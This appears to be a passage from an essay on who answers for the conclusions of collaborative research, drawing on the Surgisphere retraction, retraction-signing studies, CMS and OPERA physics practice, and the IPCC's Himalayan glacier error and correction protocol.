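*Open letter to MR Mehra, SS Desai, F Ruschitzka, and AN Patel*, written by outside scientists, soon challenged the study's statistics and the integrity of its data. With Desai's consent, his three co-authors commissioned independent reviewers to establish where the data came from, check that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. Surgisphere cited confidentiality and refused to transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or its full audit report, and the reviewers withdrew. Two weeks after publication, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine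 with or without a macrolide* (2020) that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". Desai did not sign the retraction. The day before, he had said that Surgisphere "stands behind the integrity of our studies", according to the South China Morning Post.

The New England Journal of Medicine retracted a paper that used the same source. Potts, in *Lancet Retracts Hydroxychloroquine Study*, quotes Mehra's explanation that "all the authors were not granted access to the raw data". This could mean that none of the academics had access or that only some did. The Hospitalist reported that apparently none had access in either study. Perhaps Mehra and Patel had seen processed figures and thought these were "all the data". Whatever they had seen, they could not defend the paper when critics asked about the hospitals' records.

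In September 2020, The Lancet changed the declaration that authors must sign. More than one author must now have "directly accessed and verified the data". If academics have worked with a company, one of the authors who verified the data must be from the academic team. Offord's *The Lancet Alters Editorial Practices After Surgisphere Scandal* reports that the response was mixed.

This declaration is stricter than the ICMJE's 2026 rule on data access because it requires verification. It would have been awkward for Schön because it requires a second person to have handled the data, and in most of his work no one else had. With Surgisphere, an academic who took the declaration seriously would have asked for the hospital records, met the same refusal and declined to sign. But the 2020 paper already contained a reassuring statement about access, and a careless author could sign the new declaration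 just as easily. "Verified" might mean checking a sample against patients' files, or only checking that a company's spreadsheet adds up.

### Marc Tessier-Lavigne

A senior author can also face consequences after publication. In 2023, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne announced that he would resign as president of Stanford University, although he had not fabricated any data. Ayris (2023), in *Tessier-Lavigne debacle underlines case for more transparent authorship*, reports that an inquiry had criticised papers he had co-authored, his approach to correcting published errors, and the management and oversight of his laboratories.

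Tessier-Lavigne was better placed than Mehra to deal with doubts about a paper, because the head of a laboratory can normally ask its staff for their records and write to the journal. The criticism of how he handled corrections is therefore about a guarantor's promise to answer for the work, and a guarantor can break that promise without having known of any fraud.

### Who is to blame for a colleague's fraud?

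In *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, Gert Helgesson and Stefan Eriksson consider whether the blame for fraud should fall on every author, on a guarantor or only on those involved. They argue that co-authors are responsible only if they took part in the misconduct, encouraged it, or knew of or suspected it and failed to take appropriate action. In their view, blame in research should require intention or recklessness, as it does elsewhere.

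They reject blaming a guarantor because a guarantor usually can't verify the specialists' work. Even a guarantor who could verify it would make collaboration slow and unattractive by checking everyone's results. One person can plan a study and fit its parts together without taking on moral responsibility for what the others do.

The main argument for blaming every author is deterrence. If researchers knew they would share the punishment, they would choose their colleagues more carefully and set up better checks. Helgesson and Eriksson reply that this treats innocent people as guilty, and that researchers who feel unfairly treated may behave worse. A punishment harsh enough to deter fraud might also deter people from working with anyone new. Nobody knows whether the gains would outweigh these losses, so Helgesson and Eriksson think the burden of proof lies with those who would punish the innocent.

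They have more sympathy for a milder version, which would hold all the authors responsible only when nobody could prove who was guilty. Fraudsters could no longer escape by accusing one another, and honest authors would have a reason to document their work. But some innocent people would still suffer because they couldn't prove their innocence.

This account gives the right answer for Schön and Kloc, but Batlogg is a harder case. Helgesson and Eriksson list warning signs that call for action, including results that look too good to be true and a colleague who produces more than the available time should allow. Schön's work seems to have shown both. If Batlogg still suspected nothing, he did not fail to act on a suspicion. On its own, the condition about suspicion favours credulous supervisors over sceptical ones. Helgesson and Eriksson also expect every author to be attentive to signs of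 misconduct, and a group leader could breach that duty without suspecting anything. The Beasley committee felt unqualified to resolve much the same question of how attentive a group leader has to be.

In the Surgisphere case, nobody outside the company could examine the full data, so the reviewers could not establish whether the data were false, let alone who was to blame. Under the milder deterrence rule, all four authors might have been held responsible. That would have been harsh on Ruschitzka, whom the paper did not list as having full access to the data. Mehra and Patel may have been just as innocent of fraud, but they still had to explain the paper's assurance that they had full access.

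Helgesson and Eriksson's proposal to attach duties to roles suits these cases better than blaming either everyone or one person. Batlogg was responsible for supervising, Mehra and Patel for confirming that they had the access they claimed, and Tessier-Lavigne for overseeing his laboratories and correcting the record.

### What innocent co-authors lose

Co-authors suffer from a retraction even if nobody blames them. *Costly Collaborations* (Mongeon and Larivière, 2014) studied 293 biomedical papers retracted for fraud or error between 1996 and 2006. It left out anyone identified as responsible and compared the other co-authors, about 1,040 people, with people who had published unretracted papers in the same journal issues. The table gives the median change in each group's number of papers from the five years before the retraction to the five years after it.

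| Place on the byline | Retraction for fraud | Retraction for error | No retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −65% | −36% | 0% |
| Middle | −50% | −44% | −25% |
| Last | −47% | −24% | −17% |

Twenty-eight percent of innocent co-authors on fraudulent papers published nothing in the five years after the retraction, compared with 12% of the control group. The two groups were not matched for seniority, and junior researchers may leave science for many reasons, so the comparison is imperfect. But the differences are large, and only the difference for last authors on papers with errors could easily be due to chance.

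These losses do not closely match how much each person could have known about the problem. Middle authors often contribute one specialised part, yet the output of those on fraudulent papers fell by half. Retractions for error also led to losses, which gives a team a reason to keep quiet about an honest mistake.

### Who signs the retraction?

Many teams admit their mistakes. In *Rethinking the Value of Author Contribution Statements*, Andersen and Wray (2021) examined the 77 retraction notices that Science published between 1983 and 2017 for papers by teams of two to 26 people. At least one author signed 64 of them, and editors issued the other 13. In 51 cases, which Andersen and Wray call team retractions, the whole team signed, or everyone except a member held responsible in the notice.

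| Reason for the retraction | Notices | Team retractions | Team retractions that held individuals responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 42 | 32 | 2 |
| Misconduct | 21 | 10 | 9 |
| Unclear | 14 | 9 | 6 |

When the error was honest, teams usually explained it together. One team had misread a sawtooth pattern in measurements of stretched DNA. After other scientists' research suggested a different cause, the team ran extensive new experiments and described them in the notice.

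Andersen and Wray argue that contribution statements may be unnecessary for assigning responsibility, because teams already name the culprit when there is one. The statements might even do harm. A team that accepts an error as its own has a strong incentive to work out what happened and which conclusions still hold. If the error is attributed to one member, the others have less reason to spend months on it, although they may have the expertise to correct it.

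The argument is plausible, but the retractions can't show whether contribution statements would change how teams behave. Only one of the 15 papers that Science published from 2010 onwards and later retracted had such a statement. The journal's policy may also have increased the number of team retractions. In 2002, a Science editorial explained that all of a paper's authors had to agree to its retraction. The journal can't have applied this policy strictly throughout, but the policy would have encouraged authors to sign together.

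Defenders of contributorship reply that authors can divide the work without dividing the duty to correct it. ORBIT's *Addressing Accountability and Transparency in Scientific Authorship* summarises a proposal by Kiermer and colleagues under which some authors would answer for the whole paper as well as their own parts. A notice from 2008 shows that a team can do both. One of its three authors accepted primary responsibility for his large part in acquiring and analysing the data, and the other two accepted responsibility for not being sceptical enough.

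Contribution records are also most useful when a team cannot or will not act together, as in the 26 notices that were not team retractions. Andersen and Wray leave open whether statements would help in such cases. Discover's *Authorship Means Responsibility* describes a paper whose faked data came from a student who avoided being named in the retraction notice because he or she wasn't listed as an author. A full list of contributors would have made that harder.

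Ayris goes further and suggests that CRediT can discourage the lax practices that got Tessier-Lavigne into trouble. People might take more care over work that a journal publicly links to them. But readers would probably have known that Tessier-Lavigne ran his own laboratories without the label "supervision", and no CRediT role would have obliged him to correct a paper.

### Access and control

Authors who want to correct a paper may need their co-authors' consent. Bell Labs left it to Schön's co-authors to retract the papers, and APS made prompt retraction a duty of every co-author. But Science's policy let any author block a retraction, including Schön, whom Bell Labs had just fired. He signed, and Science retracted eight papers that autumn, according to EBSCO. If he had refused, his co-authors might have been unable to carry out their duty.

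Editors have disagreed about whether they can retract a paper themselves. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* (Grieneisen and Zhang, 2012) quotes one who believed that only authors can retract a paper and that a journal can merely repudiate its association with the work. Other editors retract without the authors' consent in clear cases of fraud or error, and the Committee on Publication Ethics supports them. Many retractions still come from authors. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, a review of clinical research that excluded papers explicitly retracted for misconduct, found that authors had initiated 40% of retractions and formally made 58%.

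One author can also act without the rest. In June 2026, *Correction to “RETRACTION”* (2026) added a paragraph to the journal Ibrain's retraction notice for a study of pain treatments. A co-author had complained that the corresponding author alone had decided to retract the paper. The co-author had only analysed data, did not consider this enough for authorship, and denied having known about the problems or agreed to the retraction. The journal replied that it had written to all the authors at the addresses they gave on submission. If the complaint is accurate, a critic who wrote to this co-author would have reached someone with no say over the paper and little knowledge of its problems.

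An author's name is useful to a critic only if that author has access to the evidence and the power to stop or correct publication. Mehra and Patel could have withheld their paper, and they and their colleague withdrew it within two weeks, but they could not get the records that would have shown whether it was true. Batlogg could have insisted on watching a measurement before the papers went out. Once the raw data and the devices were gone, he could only tell a critic what questions he had asked.

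## Can anyone answer for a conclusion that no one can check whole?

If Batlogg had watched every measurement and kept every file, he could probably have answered for Schön's papers, because he was a physicist and would have understood what he saw. The guarantor of a composite conclusion can have as much access and control and still lack the training to judge most of the evidence, yet somebody has to reply when a critic objects.

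### Four ways to share responsibility

Habgood-Coote describes four arrangements, which differ in what they encourage people to check. The table adds the main drawback of each for a composite conclusion.

| Who answers | What people have reason to check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every author, for everything | The whole paper | A lot of work, much of it by people who can't judge what they are reading |
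| Each author, for a part | Their own part | Nobody has to check how the parts fit together |
| One author, for everything | The whole paper, but only one person has to | No one person knows every specialty |
| The group, as a body | The group's own procedures | A critic may not find a particular person to question |

Habgood-Coote thinks that making every author answer for everything improves papers, but it takes a great deal of work. It suits three people from one discipline, but in the blood-pressure trial, D.F. could spend a week on M.S.'s cost spreadsheet and still not know whether the method was right. Habgood-Coote thinks the ICMJE prescribes this arrangement, though its accountability criterion only requires authors to make sure that questions get answered. Dividing responsibility for the paper by part, or making one person answer for all of it, takes less work but encourages less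 thorough checking.

A group that is held collectively responsible has a reason to set up internal review and quality control. This works only if the group lasts and has officers who can act for it, as a particle physics collaboration does. Five co-authors at different universities have no such organization, so if a journal held them collectively responsible, the work of responding would probably fall to whoever replied first.

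Hardwig suggested that a group can know something that none of its members knows, but philosophers disagree about this. *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* describes problems with both views. Treating the group as a knower is a large commitment with little clear benefit, but saying that there is no knower separates knowledge from the people who have it. It may be possible to answer for a conclusion without settling this question, just as a car company can explain a fault and recall the cars without anyone deciding whether companies have beliefs.

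A group can also divide different duties in different ways. Habgood-Coote separates the duties of believing a paper's claims, keeping them consistent, knowing that they are true, and defending or retracting them. Each author might have to know their own part, while one person keeps the parts consistent and a committee decides on retractions.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose five specialists each supply one finding to the panel judging whether an AI model's release would make a biological attack more likely:

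- The model gives correct help with a difficult laboratory procedure.
- Users can get round its safeguards.
- The procedure is what defeats most amateurs.
- Some people want to attempt an attack.
- Nothing else would stop them.

Suppose also that each finding is 95% likely to be sound, and that an error in one makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely. The probability that all five are sound is

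0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.774.

The panel then has to join the findings into one claim. If this synthesis step is 90% likely to be sound, the probability that the whole argument is sound falls to

0.774 × 0.90 ≈ 0.70.

So there is a 30% chance that something in the argument is wrong, even though each specialist can truthfully report being 95% sure of their own step. For the whole argument to be 95% likely to be sound, each of the six steps would have to be more than 99% likely.

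These numbers are only an illustration. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so 0.70 is not the probability that releasing the model would raise the risk. The errors also may not be independent. If the only possible error lay in a dataset that all five specialists used, their findings would be right or wrong together, and the probability that all five were sound would be 0.95. If no two errors ever occurred together, it would be 0.75. With the synthesis step included, the probability that the whole argument is sound could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.90, depending on how the errors are related.

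The synthesis can fail even if every finding is correct. Perhaps the first specialist tested a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and the second found a trick that gets round the safeguards but makes the answers less accurate. Both findings are correct, but nobody has shown that an amateur who used the trick would get accurate answers.

If each specialist answers only for a part, nobody has to reply to a critic who points this out. The first can defend the test and the second the trick. The panel could solve this by making the synthesis step a sixth part and naming someone to answer for it. That person would have to ask each specialist what their finding assumes, then check that all the findings concern the same version of the model and the same kind of user. They wouldn't need to be a virologist. The effort would be worthwhile, because halving the chance of an error in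 the synthesis step would raise the chance that the conclusion is right from 0.70 to 0.74. Doing the same for one of the five findings would raise it only to 0.71.

If the synthesis step is a mathematical deduction that a computer has checked, as in the invariant subspace paper that Claude signed, nobody needs to vouch for it. But somebody still has to vouch that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. For example, a proof checker would accept a theorem that every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. A panel could formalize its argument too, but this would show only that the conclusion follows from the findings, and the virologist would still have to answer for the virological findings.

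### Research without an author

The philosophers Kukla, Winsberg and Huebner argue that some research has no one who can answer for it. In *Author TBD* (2012), Kukla claims that the decentralised, interdisciplinary studies that medicine treats as its gold standard are "in an important sense unauthored". On this view, ghostwriting departs less from normal practice than it seems, because these studies never had an author in the full sense.

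Kukla calls such research radically collaborative. Many specialists at different institutions contribute to it, and nobody has a central view of all their work. The three philosophers' examples are medical trials at many sites, high-energy physics and climate modelling. In *Group Accountability Versus Justified Belief*, Freedman (2015) describes one of Kukla's illustrations, a 2011 issue of the New England Journal of Medicine. Its five research articles had between 6 and 27 authors each. Most authors were writing on behalf of larger groups, and appendices listed hundreds more collaborators.

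Research can have an author even when many people do the work. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony employed political refugees and out-of-work hairdressers to calculate tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. They worked by repeated addition and subtraction, which de Prony said was all the mathematics they knew. In a passage that Habgood-Coote quotes, Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg argue that de Prony could still vouch for the tables, defend them and correct them, perhaps together with the mathematicians who had helped him set up the calculations. He could do so without having done every sum himself because he had kept control of the methods.

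Radically collaborative research lacks this control. The argument that this matters starts with what philosophers call inductive risk. Evidence alone can't settle how much evidence is enough. Researchers who demand more evidence will accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones, and the right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose doctors at forty hospitals must decide whether a patient's brief numbness was a small stroke. Those who worry most about missing a stroke will count the doubtful cases, while those who worry more about overcounting will leave them out. The forty sets of figures would look alike but rest on different standards, and the person who added them up might never find out.

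Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla call this an "opaque fracturing of interests". They think it undermines anyone's ability to vouch for a coherent justification of how the study reached its results. This is a more serious problem than a lack of expertise. A team that doesn't understand its own statistics can ask another statistician, but no specialist can recover a judgement that a doctor made in a few seconds and never wrote down.

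Freedman accepts that this is a problem for holding groups accountable, but denies that it makes their readers' beliefs unjustified. In her view, how much evidence people need depends on what they have at stake. She imagines hearing a stranger say that her favourite tennis player, Roger Federer, has lost a match. Because she cares about the result, she should check before believing it. Once her partner confirms it, she is justified, even if the stranger was careless and her partner was joking. A government minister could be justified in the same way in believing a study that nobody can answer for. But if the study were later challenged, the minister would have no one to ask for the reasons behind it, and Freedman's argument doesn't help with that.

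The sceptics' argument is less convincing when a group has standardised its choices. The forty hospitals could agree on a written definition of a stroke and send every doubtful case to one committee, as many trials do. Somebody could then answer for the standard, as de Prony could for his methods, without examining each patient. The sceptics' argument is strongest for conclusions that combine work by groups that never agreed on anything, because no one can impose a common definition on studies that have already finished.

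### Replacing the author

Habgood-Coote thinks Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg are half right. In radically collaborative research, nobody can know that the paper is true and defend it, as an author should. But everyone who worked on it still deserves credit. Since no single status can serve both purposes, he proposes replacing authors with four roles. Contributors did some of the practical or intellectual work. Writers contributed to the text and must believe it, know that it is true and keep it consistent. A spokesperson coordinates replies to criticism and decisions about retraction. A guarantor vouches that all the claims in the paper are true.

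Rennie's plan divided the work only between contributors and guarantors. Dividing it further helps when people disagree. Suppose a large team spends years building a dataset, and one member uses it to support a claim the others think is false. Under the ICMJE's rules, the others must approve the paper or give up authorship. Habgood-Coote would list them as contributors, which gives them credit without committing them to the claim.

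Habgood-Coote uses the system on his own paper. Its first page lists 41 contributors, including him, and then names him alone as spokesperson, writer and guarantor. Two of the contributors, Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright, reject an assumption the paper relies on, that researchers should assert only what they know. With an ordinary byline, they would have appeared to endorse it. But the roles are useful only if others preserve them. Boise State University's research database lists the paper's contributors where authors' names usually go, so someone who found the paper there could easily take them for its authors.

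Habgood-Coote offers three options for radically collaborative research. The team can leave the roles of writer and guarantor unfilled, do more work until somebody can fill them, or give them to a collective body. Leaving the guarantor's role unfilled would be more honest than listing several hundred names in a byline, because readers would know that nobody vouches for the whole. The danger is that the team loses nothing by leaving it unfilled. A journal could reasonably ask why nobody could take the role, and insist on a spokesperson in any case.

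His spokesperson may be more useful than his guarantor for a composite conclusion. A competent person can pass a criticism to the right specialist and insist on a proper reply without being able to judge all the evidence. A criticism of the synthesis step would go to the writers, because they are responsible for keeping the paper consistent. If nobody fills the writers' role either, the spokesperson has nobody to pass that criticism to.

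### Publishing without believing

On Habgood-Coote's account, writers have to know that what they publish is true. Dang and Bright (2021) argue in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* that this is the wrong standard for scientific results. They imagine a scientist called Zahra who tests a new hypothesis by the best methods in her field. Earlier research counts against the hypothesis and she isn't convinced of it, but she publishes a paper arguing for it. Later studies show that it was false. Dang and Bright think she behaved just as a scientist should.

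Their real example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912, he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consisted of material particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. He knew that Charles Barkla's experiments counted against him, and in a private letter of 1910 he described his theory as only the best available model. The theory was wrong, but Bragg and Barkla had produced their X-rays in different ways, and the conflict between their results helped physicists discover that how X-rays are produced affects their energy. Both men later won Nobel Prizes for work on X-rays.

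Dang and Bright argue that science needs such disagreements. Researchers divide up the possible approaches, and although at most one of two conflicting theories can be right, both sides have to publish for others to learn from the conflict. Researchers also know how often results in their field turn out to be false. If they had to believe their own results, they would have to ignore this or think themselves exceptional, and Dang and Bright argue that neither should be a requirement for doing research.

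Dang and Bright propose a weaker standard. Researchers must follow their field's methods and consult the earlier work that the field expects them to know. Their conclusion should be one that would be justified if the evidence gathered this way were all there was. Authors could also avoid the problem by hedging, for example by writing that their data suggest a conclusion. Dang and Bright accept that this is possible but are more interested in which claims other scientists should take up and test.

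If Dang and Bright are right, it isn't a scandal that many of the Higgs paper's authors had no view on its result. Their defence doesn't cover advice to the public. They exclude statements to policy-makers from their argument and say that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are "properly held to a different standard", though they don't say what that standard is.

There are good reasons for the exclusion. A bold claim in a physics journal is useful because rivals will test it before much depends on it. But a minister may have to act on a claim before anyone can test it, and if it is wrong, people outside physics will suffer. Ministers also take advice to be a judgement on all the evidence, and Dang and Bright say a scientific paper need not provide one.

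But the two audiences are hard to separate. The Lancet, a journal for doctors and researchers, published the hydroxychloroquine study, and the World Health Organization soon paused part of a trial because of it. Authors who can see that officials will act on a paper should probably meet the stricter standard, wherever they publish it.

Advisers don't have to be certain of everything they sign. Habgood-Coote points out that someone who says a claim is probably true needs to know only that it is probable. The panel on biological attacks could honestly report that its argument is about 70% likely to be sound, but the owner of the synthesis step would first have to work out how the specialists' doubts combine.

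### How physicists review and sign

The sceptics themselves cite high-energy physics as an example of research without an author. Its large collaborations deal with the problem by taking responsibility for their conclusions as a group and putting a lot of effort into internal review.

The author lists come from membership records and show little about who answers for what. According to CMS's *Authorship*, a new member of that collaboration can become an author after a year if they have also done enough shared duties, which include taking shifts. The requirement is four months of duties for people who registered after 1 July 2025 and six for those who registered before. For physicists and engineers, somebody must also have paid their share of the running costs. The system then makes the member an author automatically unless their team leader objects.

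The 2015 version of the CMS collaboration's constitution (CMS, 2015) let people who had been active for at least a year keep signing papers for a year after they left. It explicitly extended this right to members who had died, which helps explain why the Higgs paper had dead authors. According to ATLAS (2020), author lists are so long because each result depends on people who built and calibrated the detector or wrote the software, which makes all members "equal shareholders of the data".

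The real checking happens before publication. CMS describes the process in an account based on a 2011 article. Physicists propose an analysis to a working group. A review committee, typically of three people from elsewhere in the collaboration, questions the analysts and takes over responsibility for oversight. Two weeks before the analysts present their work for approval, they freeze the documentation so that any member can read it. Everyone who will sign the paper can comment on the draft, and the committee and the analysts then go through the whole text together. CMS acknowledges that not everybody reads everything, but says the scrutiny is enough to ensure that no journal would reject the result.

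To make sure somebody comments, CMS also asks particular institutes to review particular papers. CERN's *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews* says that CERN's CMS team gets such a request every four to six weeks on average. Two volunteers present the paper to their group, collect comments and write the review. After the collaboration's checks, a committee from CERN's physics department usually has to approve the paper too, which CERN says takes about a week.

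People outside a specialty can find mistakes that the specialists miss. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment’s 1000th paper* describes an analysis team that had quickly answered all its review committee's questions. Colleagues who weren't experts in that branch of physics, and couldn't have vouched for the analysis, then sent comments that made the team realise its results allowed a misleading interpretation it hadn't considered.

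Outsiders can't see most of this. ATLAS's internal notes record what each analyst did, but they are private. When a European committee asked about making such notes public, CMS listed arguments for and against, and one against was that "Our mistakes would be out in the open." A critic therefore has to rely on the collaboration's officers. At CMS these include an elected spokesperson, who together with the chair of the governing board can tell a journal that the collaboration doesn't endorse a submitted paper.

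CMS members who disagree with a paper can tell the chair of the authorship committee that they don't want to sign it. Because CMS adds names by default, a listed name is weak evidence that the person agrees with the paper. A missing name may be a sign of doubt, but few readers would notice one missing among thousands, and those who did wouldn't know the reason for it.

In 2011, OPERA, a smaller collaboration with an experiment at Gran Sasso in Italy, had a public disagreement of this kind. The experiment detected neutrinos, particles that barely interact with matter, that had travelled 730 km through the Earth from CERN. OPERA's members calculated that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, which contradicted special relativity. Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) reports that they argued over whether to publish and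 then voted. A majority chose to post the paper online, present it at seminars and submit it to a journal later. Members could choose whether to sign, and about ten senior people out of 170 did not.

The analysis put the odds of a statistical fluke at one in a billion. The dissenters were worried about an unknown fault in the equipment or the method, which this number didn't cover. They wanted several more months for checks, including very precise measurements of the timing cables and an independent repeat of the statistical analysis. Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and didn't sign, explained, "There are so many things that people outside can't check." Laura Patrizii, who led the Bologna group and did sign, said the dissenters didn't think anyone was hiding a mistake.

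In the autumn, CERN sent the neutrinos in shorter bursts, which made it easier to match departures with arrivals. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive early, and the collaboration wrote a new version of the paper. Its spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, told the press that this time "they all signed", according to The New York Times' *Neutrino Finding Is Repeated in Second Experiment, Opera Scientists Say*. The repeat dealt with one of the dissenters' concerns but couldn't rule out a fault in the timing equipment.

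Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) reports that in February 2012 OPERA told its funders it had found two possible sources of error, one that would have made the neutrinos seem faster and one that would have made them seem slower. By the end of March, its members had shown that a faulty cable and flawed timing in the master clock had skewed the measurements, according to Scientific American's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*. Ereditato and the experiment's coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned. Gizmodo's *Two leaders of “Faster-Than-Light” Neutrino Team Resign* says this followed a move by 16 of the collaboration's 29 group leaders.

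The missing signatures in September were a better guide to the result than the full list in November, but outsiders understood the warning only because Hagner and others explained themselves to a journalist. Readers would have learned much more if a dissenter could have added one sentence to the paper saying which check was missing.

OPERA answered for its mistake within about six months of the announcement. It could do so because the detector, the cables and the people who understood them were all still there.

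## How do expert panels say who answers for their reports?

OPERA's members found their mistake by testing their own equipment, but an expert panel mostly assesses research that other people have published. By the time a critic finds an error in its report, the experts who wrote the passage may have gone back to their ordinary jobs. Unless the panel has decided in advance who handles complaints, the critic may have nobody to write to.

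### The IPCC's written duties

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of governments that recruits scientists to assess climate research. A full assessment generally has three volumes, one from each working group, and every chapter has its own team. The IPCC (2013) lists the team members' duties in an annex to its procedures for preparing reports, and a guide from the InterAcademy Partnership (2025) still refers readers to that annex.

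| Role | What the person does | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Lead author | Combines published research, contributed material and review comments into a section | The content of the chapter, jointly with the other lead authors |
| Coordinating lead author | Works as a lead author and also coordinates a major section | The same, and whether the section is complete and coherent |
| Contributing author | Supplies text, graphs or data | Backing up the contribution with references |
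| Expert reviewer | Comments on drafts | Nothing in the final text |
| Review editor | Makes sure the authors properly consider every substantive comment | The handling of comments, but not the final text |

The IPCC calls synthesis the essence of a lead author's task, and a lead author need not write any original text. CRediT has no role for synthesis, but at the IPCC the people who do it also answer for the result, at least within a chapter. Lead authors may edit, merge or amend whatever contributing authors send in, so it would be unfair to hold contributing authors to the final wording. The report still names them, which makes them much like Habgood-Coote's contributors.

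IPCC lead authors must record any scientifically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, and review editors must ensure that significant remaining differences appear in an annex. An author with doubts like those of OPERA's dissenters should therefore be able to get the reasons for them into the report itself.

A reader who disputes one sentence still finds the names of a whole team rather than the one person who answers for it. Early on, the IPCC's secretariat tells governments which general area each author will contribute to, but the procedures don't require anyone to print these areas beside the names.

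Different people answer for the Summary for Policymakers, the part ministers are most likely to read. The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting it, and governments then approve it line by line. Governments only "accept" the chapters, which means they consider each one comprehensive, objective and balanced but haven't agreed on every line. The cover of the full volume must say that governments have not approved it in detail, which helps readers see how far the endorsement goes.

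The summary is a more awkward case, because the co-chairs may have to defend a phrase that diplomats negotiated. The coordinating lead authors should be consulted to keep the summary consistent with the chapters, but the chapters can also be changed to match the summary. Once governments have accepted a chapter, its lead authors may change its substance only for this reason, and they must list the changes in writing. This is reasonable if the negotiation exposed a badly worded finding, but it means that a lead author could be answering for a sentence whose wording began with government delegates.

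### The Himalayan glaciers

The 2007 volume from the IPCC's Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, contained a bad mistake. It put a "very high" likelihood on the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 or sooner if the Earth kept warming at the current rate (Berini, 2010). The IPCC had already published *Tasks and Responsibilities for Lead Authors, Coordinating Lead Authors, Contributing Authors* (2003), so it could not blame the mistake on a lack of written duties.

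The date came from a news report in New Scientist. According to MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010), the chapter cited a different document, which had cited New Scientist. A reviewer who looked only at the reference could not have seen how weak the evidence was.

The chapter also contradicted itself. According to the next sentence, the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Scientific American reports that David Saltz, an ecologist who reviewed the draft, commented, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." He didn't need to know anything about glaciers to notice the contradiction, but the authors left both sentences in.

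In August 2010, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published a review of the IPCC's procedures. News reports of its findings disagree about who had objected to the date. Scientific American counts at least three reviewers, including the government of India. The Hindu reports that six experts read the first draft of the section without criticising it, and that two comments on the second draft, neither from India, questioned the claim. Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate* counts 18 reviewers over both drafts, two of whom suggested changes based on peer-reviewed studies. In all three accounts, reviewers had warned the authors, but the error stayed in the text. The IPCC's procedures now require it to publish the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies once a report is final, so readers of later reports shouldn't have to rely on journalists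 to learn who objected.

The Council found that lead authors had not seriously pursued the reviewers' comments, according to Down To Earth. It also thought that review editors could reduce the number of errors through "stronger enforcement of existing IPCC procedures", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on*. So the IPCC had assigned the right duties, but the people who held them hadn't carried them out.

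The review editor's position is weak. Review editors can insist that authors consider a comment, and they must report to the working group on how the review went. But they can't change the text, because the lead authors are responsible for it. An editor who feels that the authors have dismissed a comment has to persuade them or complain to someone else.

The IPCC also had people who could easily have caught the mistake, but they were working on another volume. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist, told MIT Technology Review that any of the many glaciologists in Working Group I, which covers the physical science, would have spotted it by reading the Working Group II report carefully. Under the 2013 procedures, authors and co-chairs are asked to cross-check the parts of another group's report that overlap with their own. This makes them responsible for the check, but a co-chair still has to recognise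 that a claim about glaciers in a chapter on Asia needs a glaciologist to check it.

On 20 January 2010, the IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and co-chairs issued a statement in which they identified the paragraph, noted that the Technical Summary repeated part of it, and expressed regret (IPCC, 2010). They also pointed out that the broader conclusion about shrinking glaciers in the Synthesis Report, which combines the three volumes, was still sound. They acknowledged that the standards of evidence "were not applied properly", but did not say who had failed to apply them or give a better estimate. Berini reports that the Council criticized the IPCC for taking more than a month to respond and even then neither explicitly acknowledging the error nor issuing a retraction.

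The leaders may have wanted to shield a few volunteers from a great deal of hostile attention, and readers didn't need anyone to blame. But readers did need to know what the chapter should have said, and the lead authors had a duty to tell them. A year later, Carbon Brief reported that this was still the only substantial error critics had found in the 938-page volume. The roles had evidently worked well enough elsewhere, but the IPCC had no good way to respond when they failed.

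### The IPCC's error protocol

In May 2011, the IPCC adopted a protocol for correcting its reports. It covers errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, but not new evidence or differences of opinion. The 2035 date would qualify because the evidence for it was already poor in 2007, whereas a better measurement of melting from 2012 would count as new evidence.

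If a glaciologist reported the date under this protocol, the case would go through up to six steps:

1. The IPCC's secretariat records the claim and sends it to the current co-chairs of Working Group II.
2. The co-chairs and the group's other elected officers decide whether to act. If they all agree that no action is needed, the case closes. Otherwise, the co-chairs consult the coordinating lead authors of the chapter.
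3. If those authors accept that there is an error, they draft a correction, with outside help if they need it. The officers approve it and the IPCC publishes it.
4. If the authors deny the error, they explain why in writing. Two of the officers and at least one other expert then review the passage, and the case closes if they side with the authors.
5. If the reviewers find an error and the authors still disagree, a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the chapter examines it.
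6. If the committee finds an error and the authors and officers still cannot agree, the IPCC's chair signs a "Contested Erratum". It tells readers about the claimed error and explains that the matter must wait for a new assessment.

The original authors therefore have a say but, unlike Schön under Science's retraction policy, no veto. The protocol also gives the main duty to whoever is co-chair at the time, whereas a BMJ guarantor's promise stays with the person who made it. If the original authors are unavailable, the co-chairs choose the best-qualified people to replace them.

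The process has weaknesses. The officers can close a case at the second step without consulting any outsiders. A dispute can also be slow, since the time limits for setting up and completing the two reviews add up to eight months. And governments, or a committee acting for them, must approve any correction to the Summary for Policymakers before the IPCC can publish it. But a critic can find out from the protocol where to write, who must reply and what happens if the authors won't change their minds.

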